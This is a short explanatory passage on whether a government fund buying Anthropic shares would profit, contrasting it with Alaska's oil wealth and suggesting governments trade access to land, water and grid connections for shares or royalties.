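A government fund that bought Anthropic shares now would pay in advance for the profits investors expect, because the share price already includes them. It would gain only if those profits turned out larger than expected. If competition forced companies to pass their cost savings on to buyers, as it did with television panels, the shares could lose most of their value. Alaska avoided paying in advance because the state already owned the oil. Governments own less of what AI needs, but they control some of it, including public land, water and permission to connect to the grid, and they could ask for shares or royalties in return for access.
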